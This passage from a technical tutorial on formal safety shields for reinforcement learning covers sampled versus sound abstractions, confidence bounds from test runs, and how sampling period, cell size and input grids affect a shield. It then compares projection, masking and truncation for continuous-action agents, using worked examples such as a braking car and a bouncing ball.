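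The one-dimensional system x⁺ = 1.5x + u shows how this happens. At η = 1, the exact abstraction has an empty winning region. Suppose a designer simulates only the centre of each cell. Input −0.5 keeps the centre of cell 1 at 1, input 0 keeps the centre of cell 0 at 0, and input 0.5 keeps the centre of cell −1 at −1. All three safe cells appear to be winning, so the computed winning region is [−1.5, 1.5] instead of the true [−1, 1].

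Simulating both ends of each cell corrects this. The ends of cell 1 move to 0.25 and 1.75, and the second lies in the unsafe cell 2. At all four cell sizes tried earlier, simulating the two end points gives the same winning region as using exact images, even though it still misses transitions. At η = 0.5, for example, input 0.5 sends the ends of cell 0 to cells 0 and 1, so the simulation misses the transition to cell 0.5 between them. This is harmless because cell 1 is losing, so the shield blocks the input anyway. Brorholt and colleagues also expect the game to be robust to small errors in the lists.

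Sampling favours the controller, so if the sampled game has no winning cells, no sound method will find any on the same grid. This is because a sound list of transitions must include every one that the simulations found.

In the 2023 experiments with a voltage converter, two points per dimension gave a shield at a cell width of 0.05, but three or four points marked the initial state as unsafe. The first shield therefore existed only because the simulations had missed transitions. The researchers still found no unsafe run in a million, so the converter may be safe under that shield, but a grid this coarse can't prove it. In the experiments with the ball, at a cell width of 0.02, the shield with n = 2 led to an unsafe run, while those with n = 4, 8 and 16 did not.

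### How many moves the lists cover

To measure how much sampling misses, Brorholt and colleagues built transition lists for the ball with various cell sizes and values of n. They drew 100 million random states, with heights from 0 to 15 m and velocities from −15 to 15 m/s. From each state they simulated one period under a random action and checked whether the lists included the move. With n = 3 and cells up to 1 wide, the lists covered more than 99% of the moves. Adding points improved accuracy more than shrinking the cells did.

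The reason is probably geometric. Motion is nearly linear across a small cell, so halving the cell size also halves the size of its image, and the sample points miss about the same share of successors as before. Adding points narrows the gaps between simulated end states relative to the cell size, so the samples are less likely to skip a cell.

An accuracy of 99% is less reassuring than it sounds. The ball game has 1,200 decisions in two minutes, so a run through typical states would include about 12 moves that the lists lack. Most are probably harmless because they lead to winning cells. But the experiment counted all missed moves alike. A transition that is possible only from a tiny corner of a cell hardly affects the percentage, yet missing it is enough to break the soundness proof.

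### What a million safe runs establish

The researchers also tested the finished shields with an agent that picked at random among the allowed actions, because a trained agent might avoid danger by itself and so barely test the shield. If a million runs were all safe, they computed a 99% confidence interval for the probability that a run is safe. They report [99.9999%, 100%] for the ball and [99.9995%, 100%] for three other models.

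If each run fails with probability p, the chance that N runs are all safe is (1 − p)ᴺ. The usual two-sided 99% interval rules out any p for which this chance is below 0.5%, which leaves p ≤ 5.3/N. A million safe runs therefore support 99.9995%, and the ball's 99.9999% would need about five million. The later tests of UPPAAL COSHY used 10,000 runs, which support 99.947%. (One table there has 99.47%, apparently a misprint.)

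For the ball, the data can't rule out a failure rate as high as 5.3 per million two-minute runs, which would be about 1.4 failures in a year of continuous play. No finite number of safe runs can show that the rate is zero.

The interval also applies only to the agent, starting states and model used in the test. A million runs of the ball game contain 1.2 billion decisions. If a failure required 40 particular choices in a row, with both actions allowed each time, a random agent would have only about a 1 in 900 chance of producing it in the whole test. A learning agent that is penalized for every hit might learn such a sequence and repeat it. It therefore makes sense to test the trained agent too, as Brorholt and colleagues did with their 10,000 runs. A soundness proof covers every agent and every state in the winning region, but it too depends on the accuracy of the model.

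### Adding a margin around the samples

Recovering a proof requires an assumption about the states between the samples. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guarantees based on statistics, Lipschitz continuity, and known structure such as monotonicity.

If the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L, two states a distance d apart are at most Ld apart after one period under the same input. If every state in a cell is within ρ of a sample, the designer can list every cell within Lρ of a simulated end point. For a system without disturbances, this list includes every cell reachable from the original cell in one period under that input. The method amounts to splitting the cell and using a growth bound on each piece, with a single constant in place of β. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables,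 and the simulator must be able to start from any chosen state.

The bouncing ball has no such constant. Two balls can start in almost the same state, but one bounces just before the period ends while the other is still falling. They finish with nearly opposite velocities, however close they were at the start. The designer would have to treat the two cases separately.

Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, learn a growth bound from random samples instead. For each cell and input, they simulate the centre and many random states, fit the smallest growth bound that covers these samples, and add a margin for the states they didn't sample. Without disturbances, the margin is proportional to L and to ε^(1/k), where a smaller ε requires more samples. With their ε = 0.01, ε^(1/k) is 0.1 for two state variables, 0.22 for three and 0.46 for six.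 Reducing it to 0.1 for six variables would require an ε of one in a million and roughly 10,000 times as many samples.

Kazemi and colleagues compared several methods on a model of a power grid that must keep its frequency within limits. With the margin, their winning region lay entirely inside the one computed from the known equations and covered 91.2% of it. With L alone as the growth bound, the region covered only 78.8%. A statistical method without the margin gave a region with 1,079 cells outside the one from the equations. They found a state there from which the chosen input, under the largest disturbances, took the system out of the supposed winning region.

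They aim for 99% confidence that the whole abstraction is correct, but this depends on L, which they also estimate from simulations. They measure how far pairs of nearby states separate, fit a distribution to the largest ratios, and use that distribution's upper limit as L. This estimate is guaranteed to reach the true value only with infinitely many samples, so the 99% doesn't account for the risk that the estimate is too low.

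### Probably approximately correct abstractions

Other methods make no assumption about smoothness and accept a small share of errors. *Probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantees have two parts: an error level μ, and a confidence 1 − δ that the error really is that small. Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021), in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, draw M random states from each cell and list the cells they reach. If N is the number of cells and N_u the number of inputs, they require

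M ≥ (1/μ) · (N ln 2 + ln(N·N_u/δ)).

With confidence 1 − δ, every list then covers at least a share 1 − μ of the random states in its cell. The term N ln 2 appears because the proof allows any of the 2ᴺ sets of cells to be the true successor set. Knowing in advance that successors lie close together could reduce this term considerably.

The table compares published sample sizes.

| Method and system | Cells × inputs | Simulations per cell and input | Intended guarantee |
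|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues, voltage converter | 40,000 × 2 | 1,807 | No missed transitions, 99% confidence |
| Kazemi and colleagues, power grid | 228,480 × 20 | 3,290 | No missed transitions, 99% confidence |
| Devonport and colleagues, ship | 3,375 × 64 | 23,655 | At least 90% covered, 99.9999% confidence |

Building the ship's abstraction took about five billion simulations and 18 hours, and its guarantee is still weak over many steps. For m steps, Devonport and colleagues prove a success probability of at least (1 − μ)ᵐ. The ship has two minutes to reach its target and makes a decision every five seconds, so with μ = 0.1 the bound is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. A 99% bound over 1,200 decisions would take about 280 million simulations per cell and input on the same grid. For a shield that has to work forever, the bound falls to zero for any fixed μ.

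Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that, at every step, the state is distributed within its cell as the samples were. But a controller can keep returning to the same corner of a cell and encounter the same missed transition each time. *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* (2024) makes a related criticism of an earlier method, that chaining one-step samples violates the assumptions behind the PAC bound. It samples whole trajectories instead, and needs partial knowledge of the dynamics to extend its guarantee to trajectories longer than those sampled.

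### Probabilistic shields and known structure

Statistics alone can't show that a transition is impossible. If none of 1,000 simulations reaches a cell, the probability of reaching it may still be as high as 0.5% at 99% confidence. The safety game treats all possible transitions alike, however unlikely they are, so if every unseen transition were counted as possible, the shield would allow almost no actions.

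Recent work on random systems therefore often keeps the transition probabilities. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) uses noisy samples and a Lipschitz constant to give each transition a range of probabilities. The resulting model has a PAC guarantee. *DARSY* (2026) builds on this approach in a software tool that needs only a resettable simulator and a Lipschitz constant. Its controllers have a guarantee about the probability of completing a task.

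*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields from such uncertain models and proves that each shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for every model consistent with the estimated ranges. In its experiments, the shielded agents earned more reward as the number of samples increased. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses some runs to enlarge the shield and separate runs to certify it, and the agent uses only the certified version. An action that looked safe because of lucky samples is therefore checked against different samples before the agent can use it.

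Knowing a system's structure can restore an absolute guarantee with much less data. If the designer knows that a system without disturbances is monotone, for instance, simulations from two corners of a cell are enough to compute a sound successor box. Samari and colleagues' method in *Abstraction-based Control of Unknown Continuous-Space Models with Just Two Trajectories* (2024) needs only two recorded trajectories, but it applies to systems with polynomial dynamics in which the input enters linearly.

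### Simulating first and proving later

Brorholt and colleagues suggest using formal methods to verify a sampled shield. On a given grid, every cell that a sound method would find winning is also winning in the sampled game. The sound computation can therefore start from the sampled winning region instead of the whole safe set and reach the same result, skipping every cell and input that the simulations have ruled out. For the ball, however, the shield allows both actions in most of the winning region, so a reachability tool would still have to check most of that region.

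## Choosing the sampling period together with the cell size

The successors a tool finds for a cell depend on the sampling period τ, whether the tool bounds them or simulates them. A long period spreads the states of one cell over many successors, delays the controller's next decision and leaves more motion unchecked between samples. With a short period, the state moves by less than a cell between samples, which lets the adversary in the safety game speed the system up or hold it still. The designer therefore has to choose τ and the cell size η together.

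### Periods that are too long

Under a growth bound, the successor box can be e^{Lτ} times as wide as the cell, where L is the error growth rate and τ is the sampling period, so doubling the period squares this factor. If the errors in two state variables both grow at a rate of L = 1 per second, the box overlaps on average about 5 cells at τ = 0.2 s, 14 at 1 s and 70 at 2 s, whatever the cell size.

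A long period also restricts the controller. A car coasting at 4 m/s with τ = 0.8 s travels 3.2 m before it can start to brake, however accurate the abstraction is.

### Periods that are too short

Suppose a car moves at 1 m/s, the position cells are 0.2 m wide, and the sampling period τ is 0.05 s. In one period the car moves 0.05 m, a quarter of a cell. States in the last quarter of the cell cross into the next one and the others stay, so the successors are the cell itself and its neighbour. Both transitions are real, so a tighter bound on the reachable set cannot remove them.

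If the adversary always picks the cell itself, the abstract car never moves. If it always picks the neighbour, the car advances 0.2 m every 0.05 s, which amounts to 4 m/s. For a constant speed v and half-open cells, the abstract speed can be anywhere between

(η/τ)⌊vτ/η⌋ and (η/τ)⌈vτ/η⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding down and up to a whole number. The two differ by η/τ unless the car moves a whole number of cells per period. Halving τ on the same grid therefore doubles the range of artificial speeds.

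*Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (Janssens, Banse and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how such errors build up. Two steps of length τ lead from one cell to 12 possible cells, three of which touch an obstacle. One step of length 2τ under the same input leads to only four cells, all free of obstacles. The two-step version is worse because it restarts from whole cells after the first step.

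Self-loops also become common when cells are large relative to the distance moved in one step. In the hill-climbing car model of Peper and colleagues, coarsening the grid from 100 × 100 to 20 × 20 with the same time step raised the share of cells with a self-loop from 3.7% to 65.7%. The share of truly successful cells that the model checker could verify fell from 83.6% to 8.1%, though self-loops may not explain the whole drop because coarser cells also add other false paths.

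For tasks with a goal, a tool can delete the self-loops that it certifies as temporary. Peper and colleagues certify them by intersecting the cell with a box around its image and repeating until the intersection is empty. *Model Based Synthesis of Control Software from System Level Formal Specifications* (2011) checks whether some coordinate increases in every move that stays in the cell, or decreases in every such move. If so, the state must eventually leave the cell.

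For a shield that only has to keep the system safe, the problem is instead that the adversary can hold one variable in its interval while another keeps moving.

### A car that cannot brake

Suppose a car approaches a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². The grid has position cells 0.2 m wide and speed cells 0.5 m/s wide, the first covering speeds above 0 and up to 0.5 m/s. Standstill has its own cell because otherwise the lowest speed cell would contain both stopped and slowly moving cars, and the adversary could keep the car in that cell and move it forward forever, whatever the sampling period.

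With τ = 0.05 s, braking reduces the speed by 0.25 m/s per step, half the width of a speed cell. A car in the upper half of its speed cell is still in that cell one step later. The adversary can therefore keep the car in the same speed cell at every step while moving it one position cell closer to the wall. This makes every moving state in front of the wall losing, at any distance, so the shield only allows a parked car to stay parked.

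To find the condition that prevents this, let w be the width of a speed cell and a the smallest deceleration that the brakes guarantee. Braking for one period moves the speeds between kw and (k + 1)w down by aτ. The highest of them leaves the cell if (k + 1)w − aτ ≤ kw, which simplifies to

aτ ≥ w.

With closed cells, a speed on the old cell's boundary still counts as inside it, so aτ must exceed w. At τ = 0.2 s, braking reduces speed by 1 m/s per step, which is twice the cell width, so the condition holds for both kinds of cell. At τ = 0.05 s, the speed cells would have to be at most 0.25 m/s wide.

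Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee full braking power. The adversary rounds each drop in speed down to a whole number of cells, so with half-open cells the abstract car brakes at

(w/τ)⌊aτ/w⌋.

At τ = 0.2 s, speed cells 0.5 m/s wide give the full 5 m/s², but narrower cells of 0.4 m/s give only 4 m/s². If the cells are closed, it is unfavourable for the speed change per sampling period to be an exact multiple of the cell width, and the 0.5 m/s cells then give only 2.5 m/s².

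The position cells also add distance. At τ = 0.2 s, a car travelling at more than 3.5 and at most 4 m/s moves at most 0.7 m in the first braking step, then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 m. These add up to the true stopping distance of 1.6 m. On the grid, the same steps can take the car forward by 4, 3, 2 and 1 cells, or 2 m in total. The table gives the free road that the half-open grid requires beyond the car's current position cell.

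| Sampling period | To brake at once | To coast for one period, then brake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | no distance is enough | no distance is enough |
| 0.1 s | 2.4 m | 2.8 m |
| 0.2 s | 2.0 m | 2.8 m |
| 0.4 s | 1.6 m | 3.2 m |
| 0.8 s | 1.6 m | 4.8 m |

Longer sampling periods reduce the rounding losses while the car brakes, but they force it to coast for longer before it can brake. The second effect outweighs the first somewhere above 0.2 s.

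The same condition applies to any variable that the controller has to change to avoid danger. In the cart-pole model of Brorholt and colleagues, the period is 0.02 s, and a full push changes the angular velocity of an upright pole by about 0.29 rad/s per period. If a grid from −3 to 3 rad/s had 20 cells, each would be 0.3 rad/s wide, and a full push might not move the velocity into a different cell. With 30 cells, each would be 0.2 rad/s wide, which meets the condition. This may partly explain why their 20 × 20 grid failed and their 30 × 30 grid worked.

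### The condition for incrementally stable systems

For incrementally stable switched systems, the kind that CoSyMA handles, a theorem gives the grid that each period requires. Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, consider abstractions that round the end of each step to a nearby grid point. If the grid points are η apart in each of n dimensions, rounding moves a state by at most ρ = η√n/2. (The paper uses the letter η for this distance.)

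The theorem needs a Lyapunov function V(x, y) that measures how far apart two states are and decays at a rate of at least κ in every mode. Three increasing functions relate it to ordinary distance:

- α₁(‖x − y‖) ≤ V(x, y) ≤ α₂(‖x − y‖);
- |V(x, y) − V(x, z)| ≤ γ(‖y − z‖).

The abstraction and the sampled system can then match each other's moves to within a distance ε if

ρ ≤ min{γ⁻¹((1 − e^{−κτ}) α₁(ε)), α₂⁻¹(α₁(ε))}.

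The first term keeps rounding errors from accumulating. During one period, stability reduces V to at most e^{−κτ}V, and rounding then adds at most γ(ρ). If V starts at or below α₁(ε), it stays there as long as γ(ρ) is at most (1 − e^{−κτ}) α₁(ε). The second term ensures that every initial state has a grid point close enough to it.

A shorter period leaves less time for stability to reduce the error before the next rounding. When κτ is small, 1 − e^{−κτ} is approximately κτ, so if γ is linear, halving the period roughly halves the permitted spacing and multiplies the number of grid points by about 2ⁿ.

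Girard and colleagues applied the theorem to a DC-DC converter that must keep its current between 1.3 and 1.7 and its rescaled voltage between 5.7 and 5.8. The converter is only weakly stable, with κ = 0.014. At τ = 0.5 in the model's time units, the condition becomes ρ ≤ ε/145. For ε = 0.026, they used a spacing of 1/4000, which gave 642,001 grid points. Building the model and computing the controller took less than a minute. The controller keeps the real state within the two ranges widened by ε.

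A spacing of 1/40 needs only 85 points, but ε is 2.6, more than six times the width of the current's range, and the researchers describe this precision as useless in practice. At τ = 0.05, the formula requires ρ ≤ ε/1447, so keeping ε at 0.026 would take about 64 million points. At τ = 5, ρ ≤ ε/15 would be enough, but one period in the first mode would raise the current by about 1.5, nearly four times the width of its range.

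The second example has no common Lyapunov function, so the controller must keep each mode for at least 2 time units, which is four sampling periods at τ = 0.5. Each state of the model must therefore include the current mode and how many of the four periods have passed. With two modes, each of the 962,001 grid points appears eight times, which gives 7,696,008 states. Halving τ would double the number of periods to track and also require a finer grid.

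The formula doesn't apply to the car, because two cars at the same speed never get closer together. Rounding to the nearest point would also be dangerous. At 1 m/s with η = 0.2 m and τ = 0.05 s, the car moves less than half a cell per step, so the model would round it back to its starting point every time. The shield would then allow the car to drive into the wall.

### Several periods in one abstraction

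Braking and coasting don't have to use the same period. Suppose the shield's actions on the car's original grid include braking for 0.4 s and coasting for 0.05 s. Coasting moves the car forward at most one cell and braking at most eight more, so the car can coast once and still stop within 1.8 m. The real car needs exactly this distance at 4 m/s, while the best single period in the table requires 2.8 m.

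An input in such an abstraction is a pair of a control value and a duration, and the agent has to hold the value for the whole duration. Janssens and colleagues prove that this construction satisfies a feedback refinement relation, so it is sound. Holding an input over several short steps gives the same benefit only if the tool computes the image of the starting cell over all the steps at once, because chaining the short transitions would bring the rounding back.

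Combining several sampling periods helped in two test tasks. The first was to swing a pendulum up from its lowest position. The method found no solution with any single period of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 s, but found one with all five together. The second was to drive a vehicle across a maze. Of the four periods from 0.2 to 0.5 s, only 0.3 s worked alone, with a guaranteed time of 138.6 s, and combining all four reduced this to 97.2 s. Both tasks require reaching a goal, so a shield that only has to keep the system safe may gain less.

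Each extra duration adds another set of transitions to compute, but for incrementally stable systems, longer transitions also allow a coarser grid. *Synthesis of switching controllers using approximately bisimilar multiscale abstractions* describes uniform grids as computationally prohibitive for fast switching. The CoSyMA tool of Mouelhi and colleagues therefore halves the grid spacing each time it halves the period. Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis*, use a similar scheme without assuming stability, with layers (η, τ), (2η, 2τ) and (4η, 4τ). Every layer has the same ratio η/τ and the same range of artificial speeds.

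CoSyMA's controller keeps only the longest safe durations at each state. This saves computation but rules out shorter actions that are also safe, so the result isn't the most permissive shield.

A transition can also cover several control periods, and the mode can change from one to the next. Saoud and Girard (2018), in *Optimal Multirate Sampling in Symbolic Models for Incrementally Stable Switched Systems*, prove that the best number of control periods per transition depends mainly on the number of state variables and modes. Roughly, this is because the grid can be about k times coarser when each transition covers k control periods. With n state variables and m modes, this divides the number of grid points by about kⁿ, but each point needs a transition for each of the mᵏ possible mode sequences. For two variables and two modes, the number of transitions is lowest at k = 3.

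### Letting the motion set the duration

The durations don't have to be fixed in advance. In *Lazy Safety Controller Synthesis with Multi-Scale Adaptive-Sampling Abstractions of Nonlinear Systems*, Ivanova and Girard follow the reachable box until it is about to leave a block of cells around the starting cell. The block extends j cells in each direction, and each value of j gives a separate transition. They also set a maximum duration in case the state never leaves the block.

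For the car braking from 4 m/s, the transition with j = 1 ends after 0.052 s, when the car has moved one position cell. Its speed has fallen by only 0.26 m/s, so the adversary can again keep it in the same speed cell. With j = 2, the transition lasts 0.107 s, just long enough for the car to leave the speed cell. Adaptive durations therefore still depend on a good ratio between position and speed cell widths.

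*Safety controller design for incrementally stable switched systems using event-based symbolic models* also ends each transition when an event occurs. Even a controller with a fixed period may run slightly early or late. *Symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems with aperiodic time sampling* gives conditions under which a model built for one period remains valid for a range of periods around it.

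### Safety between samples

If the sampling period is long, the abstraction can miss a collision that happens between samples. Suppose an obstacle covers the road from 0.8 to 1.2 m, and a car in the first position cell coasts for one 0.4 s period at between 3.5 and 4 m/s. It ends up between 1.4 and 1.8 m, so all its successor cells are free of the obstacle, although every trajectory passes through it. The soundness proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the sampled states.

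One remedy is to enlarge the unsafe set before labelling the cells. If the speed never exceeds M, every point on a trajectory is within Mτ/2 of the sample before or after it. So if the samples stay outside an unsafe set enlarged by slightly more than Mτ/2 in the position variables, the trajectory between them stays outside the original set. This takes almost no computation, but it keeps slow cars as far from the wall as fast ones. With M = 4 m/s, the margin is 0.8 m at τ = 0.4 s and 0.1 m at τ = 0.05 s.

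The other remedy is to compute a set that contains the whole trajectory segment and block the input if that set overlaps the unsafe set. Ivanova and Girard require the reachable box to stay in the safe set at every moment from 0 to τ. *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems (Extended Version)* (2025) handles more general requirements by recording on each transition which conditions hold during the period.

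A growth bound already requires an enclosure that contains every trajectory from the cell for the whole period, but this enclosure can be too large. For example, suppose a vehicle drives a quarter circle with a radius of 1 m. The smallest upright box around its path includes the centre of the circle, so a thin post there would rule out the turn, even though the vehicle never comes within 1 m of it. Splitting the path into four equal pieces gives four smaller boxes, all at least 0.8 m from the post, but requires four boxes per cell and input instead of one. (These distances ignore the width of the starting cell.) Ivanova and Girard recommend simple interval boxes for these repeated checks, at some loss of accuracy.

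### Choosing the period first

It is easier to start with the period, because the system and the task limit τ directly, and τ then limits the cell widths. For the car, the choice could go like this:

1. **Find the longest period the task permits.** If the car should still be able to coast at 4 m/s with 3 m of free road ahead, then 4τ + 1.6 ≤ 3, so τ can be at most 0.35 s. Take 0.2 s.
2. **Check how much the successor box grows.** A box twice as wide as a cell overlaps three cells per dimension on average. If e^{Lτ} is much larger than 2, try a shorter period or a tighter bound.
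3. **Set the widths for the variables that the controller must change to avoid danger.** Braking takes off 1 m/s per period, so half-open speed cells can be 0.5 or 1 m/s wide. With closed cells, choose a width slightly below one of these.
4. **Set the position cells.** Stopping takes about v/(aτ) steps, here four, and each adds less than η to the stopping distance. To keep the total below 0.5 m, η should be at most 0.125 m.
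5. **Cover the time between samples.** Use the margin if Mτ/2 is small compared with the free space, and otherwise check the trajectory segments.

For an incrementally stable system, the bisimulation condition replaces steps 3 and 4. If the grid is still too large, the designer can add a longer duration for the braking input before increasing τ for every input. Braking for 0.4 s instead of 0.2 s allows the speed and position cells to be twice as wide, and the agent can still make its other decisions every 0.2 s.

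## Choosing the input grid, and what it leaves a learning agent

A motor can produce any force within its range, but the safety game can include only a finite list of values. Each extra value adds another set of transitions to every cell, so designers keep the list short.

### Which values to keep

In the earlier example x⁺ = 1.5x + u, suppose the actuator can now produce every u between −0.5 and 0.5. The true winning region is still [−1, 1]. If the designer keeps only multiples of 0.4, the available inputs are −0.4, 0 and 0.4. From any state x above 0.8, even the input −0.4 leads to 1.5x − 0.4, which is larger than x, so the state drifts outwards until it leaves the safe set. The winning region therefore can't extend beyond [−0.8, 0.8], however fine the cells are. At η = 0.1 with exact images, it is [−0.75, 0.75]. Using −0.5, 0 and 0.5 instead enlarges it to [−0.95, 0.95] with the same number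 of inputs.

In general, if the strongest inputs on the list are ±ū, the region can't extend beyond [−2ū, 2ū], so the list should include the actuator's limits.

Intermediate input values matter when the cells are coarse. With only −0.5 and 0.5, a controller that knows the exact state can keep all of [−1, 1] safe, but on cells with η = 0.5 the winning region is empty. Input 0.5 sends cell 0 to [0.125, 0.875], which extends past the outer edge of the last candidate cell at 0.75, and −0.5 does the same on the other side. Cell 0 is therefore removed, and cells 0.5 and −0.5 are then removed because their images overlap it. At η = 0.25, the two input values give the same winning region as all three.

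For this system, the region from −e to e is achievable if e ≤ 2ū and neighbouring inputs are at most 2e − 1.5η apart. Larger cells have wider images, so the inputs must be closer together for the controller to keep those images inside the region.

### What each cell permits

Coarse cells also rule out safe inputs inside the winning region. For example, the centre cell at η = 0.5 allowed only u = 0. We can measure this loss over the whole region by counting pairs of a state and a safe input. With the inputs −0.5, 0 and 0.5, states within 1/3 of the origin have three safe inputs, those between 1/3 and 2/3 away have two, and those further out have one. The table shows how much of this choice remains on the grid.

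| Cell size η | Winning states kept | Safe state–input pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 88% |

At every cell size, the shield loses a larger share of the safe choices than of the winning states. A plot of the winning region can therefore look nearly complete while the agent has much less freedom than the real system allows. Designers who plan to train an agent under the shield should check the number of allowed inputs per cell as well as the size of the region.

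### Values between the certified inputs

An agent with continuous actions may choose u = 0.3, which isn't on the list. In this example, any value between two allowed inputs is also safe, because its image lies between theirs and the winning region has no gaps. But when a car is heading towards a post, steering left and steering right may both be safe, while the value halfway between them steers the car into the post.

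To certify a whole range of values, the designer can treat an interval of inputs as a single abstract input. The agent may choose any value in the interval, so the successor list must include the successors of every value, as if an adversary were choosing. A growth bound can include this spread in its disturbance term, as it did the actuator errors of the landing aircraft. The shield then works as before, except that it allows or blocks whole intervals rather than single values.

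For an interval with midpoint v and width w, the exact image of cell c has its centre at 1.5c + v and radius 0.75η + w/2. If equal intervals cover the range from −0.5 to 0.5, the outermost winning edge e must satisfy

e ≤ 1 − 2w.

With η = 0.1, the results are:

| Interval width w | Number of intervals | Winning region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | [−0.85, 0.85] |
| 0.1 | 10 | [−0.75, 0.75] |
| 0.2 | 5 | [−0.55, 0.55] |

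Intervals 0.2 wide thus reduce the region from [−0.95, 0.95] to [−0.55, 0.55]. For a positive state, the interval with the strongest inward push now runs from −0.5 to −0.3, and the agent may always pick −0.3. The shield can therefore guarantee a push of only 0.3, which limits the region to [−0.6, 0.6] even with very small cells.

Most of this loss is avoidable if the designer solves the game with single values first and adds the intervals afterwards:

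1. Compute the winning region W with the inputs −0.5, 0 and 0.5.
2. For each winning cell, find the intervals of inputs that send the whole cell into W.
3. Allow every value in these intervals, along with the single values that the game has already certified.

The result is sound without running the game again, because every allowed input leads to W and every cell of W has at least one allowed input. At η = 0.1, W is [−0.95, 0.95], and a cell with centre c ≥ 0 permits every u from −0.5 to the smaller of 0.5 and 0.875 − 1.5c. (This assumes half-open cells. With closed cells, the upper limit is slightly lower.) The centre cell permits the full range, the cell centred at 0.5 permits −0.5 to 0.125, and the one at 0.9 permits only −0.5 to −0.475. Together, the cells keep about 87% of the truly safe combinations of state and input.

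### Connecting the shield to a continuous policy

The policy still has to respect these limits. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides the methods for doing this into masking, projection and replacement. Masking lets the agent choose only safe actions, projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, and replacement substitutes another safe action. The table shows several versions of these methods applied to cell 0.5, where the shield allows inputs from −0.5 to 0.125.

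| Method | Policy proposes 0.1 (allowed) | Policy proposes 0.3 (blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Random replacement | 0.1 | any value from −0.5 to 0.125 |
| Mask that rescales the range | −0.125 | 0 |
| Mask that truncates the distribution | 0.1 | cannot occur |

**Discretising the policy.** The simplest option is to let the agent choose only from the certified single values. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) does this with Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. The agent can pick only actions whose successors stay in a feasible set of abstract states. The update rule is restricted in the same way and uses the value of the best allowed action in the next state. Otherwise the agent would value a state for actions that the shield blocks.

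Discretisation needs no intervals, but Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Excluding the Irrelevant* that it may exclude the best policy. Krasowski and colleagues describe a driving study in which an agent with a discrete mask reached its goal less often than one with continuous actions and projection. They suspect the cause was that the agent had only three actions to choose from. More values would help, but the number of possible inputs grows quickly with the number of actuators. Five values for each of four rotors already give 625 inputs.

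**Projection.** If the shield certifies only single values, projection rounds every proposal to the nearest allowed one. The policy is then discrete in practice, and a small change in its output usually has no effect, so training provides little indication of which way to adjust it. If the shield certifies intervals, projection changes only the blocked proposals. It is also easy to compute, because it moves each blocked proposal to the nearest end of an interval, which takes no optimisation. This avoids a problem Krasowski and colleagues had with projection, where small numerical errors made their optimisation problems unsolvable.

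Blocked proposals still make learning harder. In cell 0.5, proposals of 0.2 and 0.5 both become 0.125 and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and compare two ways of training with it. If the designer treats the projection as part of the environment, the critic (the network that estimates how good an action is) learns to give all these proposals the same estimate. If the designer instead makes the projection part of the policy and differentiates through it, the derivative is zero in the blocked direction. Aliasing harmed the second method more, but with suitable corrections that method could match or beat the first.

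A common correction is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. This gives the agent a reason to move back towards the allowed set, but it also changes the agent's objective. Under a coarse grid, the penalty also applies when the agent proposes truly safe inputs that the shield blocks.

Projection also tends to choose the most extreme allowed action. Krasowski and colleagues warn that this often leaves few safe actions at the next step. For example, from x = 0.5 the projected input 0.125 leads to 0.875, where the shield permits only inputs from −0.5 to −0.475.

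**Rescaling.** A mask can instead map the policy's whole output range onto the allowed interval. For an output a between a_min and a_max and an allowed interval from l to h, the executed input is

l + (a − a_min)(h − l)/(a_max − a_min).

No two outputs give the same input, so there is no aliasing, but the input that each output gives changes from cell to cell. At η = 0.1, the largest output gives 0.125 in cell 0.5 and −0.025 in cell 0.6, so the input jumps by 0.15 when the state crosses the boundary. The jump shrinks with the cell size.

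Krasowski and colleagues proposed this formula for allowed sets that are boxes with the same centre as the full action range. That condition would leave only actions from −0.125 to 0.125 in cell 0.5, and none in cell 0.9. Stolz and colleagues (2024) extended masking to other convex shapes. Their ray mask, for example, moves each action along a line towards the centre of the allowed set, wherever that centre is.

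**Truncation.** Many learning algorithms draw actions from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation come from a neural network. A truncating mask removes the part of the distribution outside the allowed set and rescales the rest to a total probability of one. If F is the cumulative distribution function, the interval from l to h has probability Z = F(h) − F(l), and the mask divides the density there by Z. With a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, Z in cell 0.5 is about 0.19. Projection would move the other 81% of draws to exactly 0.125, while truncation spreads all draws over the allowed interval.

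Truncation can also handle the car in front of the post, whose allowed inputs form two separate intervals. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, choose an interval with probability proportional to its Z and then draw a value inside it. Some algorithms also need the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. The paper's formula for several intervals omits a weight in its last step. If interval i has probability wᵢ and entropy Hᵢ after truncation, the correct total is

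−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ + Σ wᵢHᵢ.

The training update also has to account for Z. In the paper's navigation tasks, agents that used the exact formulas for intervals learned well, while those that used the probabilities of the original distribution struggled or failed. The training experiments did not include unions of intervals, so there is still no evidence for the case that matters most for a shield around obstacles.

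### Which method learns best

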